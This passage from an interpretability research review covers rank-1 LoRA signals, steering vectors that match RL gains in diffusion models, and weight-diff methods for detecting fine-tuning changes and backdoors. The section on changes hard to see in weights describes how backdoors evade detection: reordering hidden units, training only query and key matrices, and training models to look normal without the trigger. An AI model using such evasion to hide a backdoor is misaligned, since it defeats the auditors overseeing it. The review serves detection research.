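The AIME figure is rough because the contest has only 30 problems. The fully fine-tuned model solved 11 more than the original model, and the rank-1 version solved 8 more.

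Each rank-1 adapter produces a single number at each token, which gives the model 448 signals, 256 in attention and 192 in the MLPs. Ward and colleagues had GPT-5-mini examine the texts where each signal was strongest. It judged 22% of the signals to have a single clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. One of these signals responded to the word "Wait", which the model writes when it reconsiders, and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 signals, GPT-5-mini judged 62% of its features to have a clear meaning, so many of the meaningful units seem to be combinations of signals. Ward and colleagues suspect, however, that a language model's labels often miss what a feature does.

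The attention signals outnumbered the MLP signals but mattered less. Removing all the attention adapters lowered the scores, though the model still did better than the original. Removing all the MLP adapters severely damaged the model and left it below the original on one of the three tests. The two groups were trained together, so this doesn't show how much attention adapters could achieve if trained alone. Half of the attention signals belong to queries and keys, which have no write direction of their own. Among the MLP adapters, those on the gate matrix had the largest average effect. That matrix reads from the residual stream, so the procedure in *Watch the Weights* wouldn't examine it.

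A rank-one output adapter writes along one fixed direction, so steering along that direction is a natural test of what it does. Ward and colleagues had to push these directions more than 50 times as hard as the model normally does before anything noticeable happened. The model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. They call the result inconclusive, and a push that large could disrupt the model whatever the direction represents.

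### Steering vectors that reproduce reinforcement learning

Fixed vectors worked much better in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion transformers generate images or video by gradually removing noise. Meral and colleagues took public models that others had improved with RL, for instance to render text in images correctly. They froze the original model, added a trainable vector to the output of each block, and trained these vectors to make the model's predictions match those of the RL version. Each vector stayed the same across all prompts and all tokens in a given stream.

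They recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the reward gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. In two further runs, using RL to train only the vectors produced slightly larger gains than ordinary RL. Meral and colleagues also cite work on language models by Sinii and colleagues, in which steering vectors trained with RL matched or nearly matched full RL on mathematics.

A fixed vector can help with different prompts because the original model responds to it differently each time. In the image models, image tokens attend to both image and text tokens. Let $m_i$ be the share of attention that image token $i$ gives to text. If the vector shifts every text key by the same $\delta$, and the rest of the scores stay fixed, the new share $m_i'$ satisfies

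$$\frac{m_i'}{1-m_i'} = \frac{m_i}{1-m_i}\; e^{\,q_i \cdot \delta/\sqrt{d_{head}}} .$$

The exponential depends on the query $q_i$, so the effect differs between image tokens. If the exponential equals 4, an attention share of 0.2 rises to 0.5. If the vector had shifted the image keys equally, the softmax would have cancelled the shift. When Meral and colleagues blocked this route by giving image tokens the original text keys and values, only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the gain in human-preference scores remained. In the RL models, the same intervention left 26.4% and 24.5% of the respective gains. The vectors and RL therefore seem to work largely through the same route, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than equal rewards would be.

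These results support looking for fixed directions, but the most obvious candidate, the average activation change between the original and RL models, may be the wrong one. It recovered only 21.5% of the text-rendering gain. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to that average kept 96% of their gain, so the direction that improved the text was almost unrelated to the average change.

This is compatible with the failed steering in Qwen. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors in all the blocks together, while Ward and colleagues pushed along directions that a LoRA had already learned. The kind of training also differed. When supervised fine-tuning taught an image model to draw people it had never seen, fixed vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain, and a LoRA of the same size did better. Learning new content may require more input-dependent changes than improving a model with RL does.

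### Changes that are hard to see in the weights

All the methods that subtract weights need the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection rates on the five RL backdoors ranged from 7% to 100%, at a false-positive rate of about 10%. The two models' internal coordinates also have to match. Reordering a model's hidden units can leave its behaviour unchanged while making nearly every weight look different, and Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that this defeats the weight-based methods. Comparing OV matrices would solve the problem for coordinates inside a head, but MLP neurons, reordered heads and the residual stream would still need matching.

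If training changes only the queries and keys, the OV matrices stay the same and there is no new write direction to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training only the matrices that read from the residual stream hid a backdoor from the weight-based methods. Splitting such a change by head would reveal the part in the values, but finding the rest requires examining $\Delta W_{QK}$.

Khilar tried this by building a table of how fine-tuning changed the attention score between every pair of tokens, then subtracting the mean of each row and each column. This didn't reveal the triggers. Subtracting the column means may have been part of the problem, because if every token learns to attend to the trigger, the trigger's whole column rises, and subtracting its mean removes that change. Subtracting only the row means would have kept it.

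Methods that compare activations or outputs can find backdoors hidden in the reading matrices, but they can miss backdoors in models trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger is absent. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, looks for tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised on ordinary text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models this way, the hidden behaviour dropped far down Diff Mining's lists, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. No single method they tried resisted both kinds of evasion.

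### Test models that are too easy

Most of the successes above come from models trained on something narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, including some trained on false facts about baking cakes and one trained to express a love of cats. For each model, the researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Translating this average into words often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given these results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

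The trace appears even on text unrelated to the training. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model learns to always lean towards it. Removing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data but better on unrelated data, which fits this explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model learned the intended behaviour less well.

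These measurements are of activations, and nobody has shown that the singular vectors of an OV change fade in the same way. They probably would to some extent, because varied training data change the weights in many directions, which makes a behaviour found in only a few examples less likely to appear in the top 20. This may be why the political directions were missing in OLMo. LoRA could exaggerate the methods' effectiveness even more, because its intruder dimensions can make a change stand out more than it would after full fine-tuning.

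The same concern applies to training a language model to read weight changes directly. *WaXup* (2026) trains one on 4,660 LoRA updates to Gemma 3 1B and tests whether it can name the topic behind each of 100 new ones. It performs better than an earlier version when the new updates differ in rank from the training updates. However, each update in this benchmark comes from a model trained on a single topic. A harder test for any of these methods would hide a small amount of unusual data in a large and varied training set, and include control models trained without that data.
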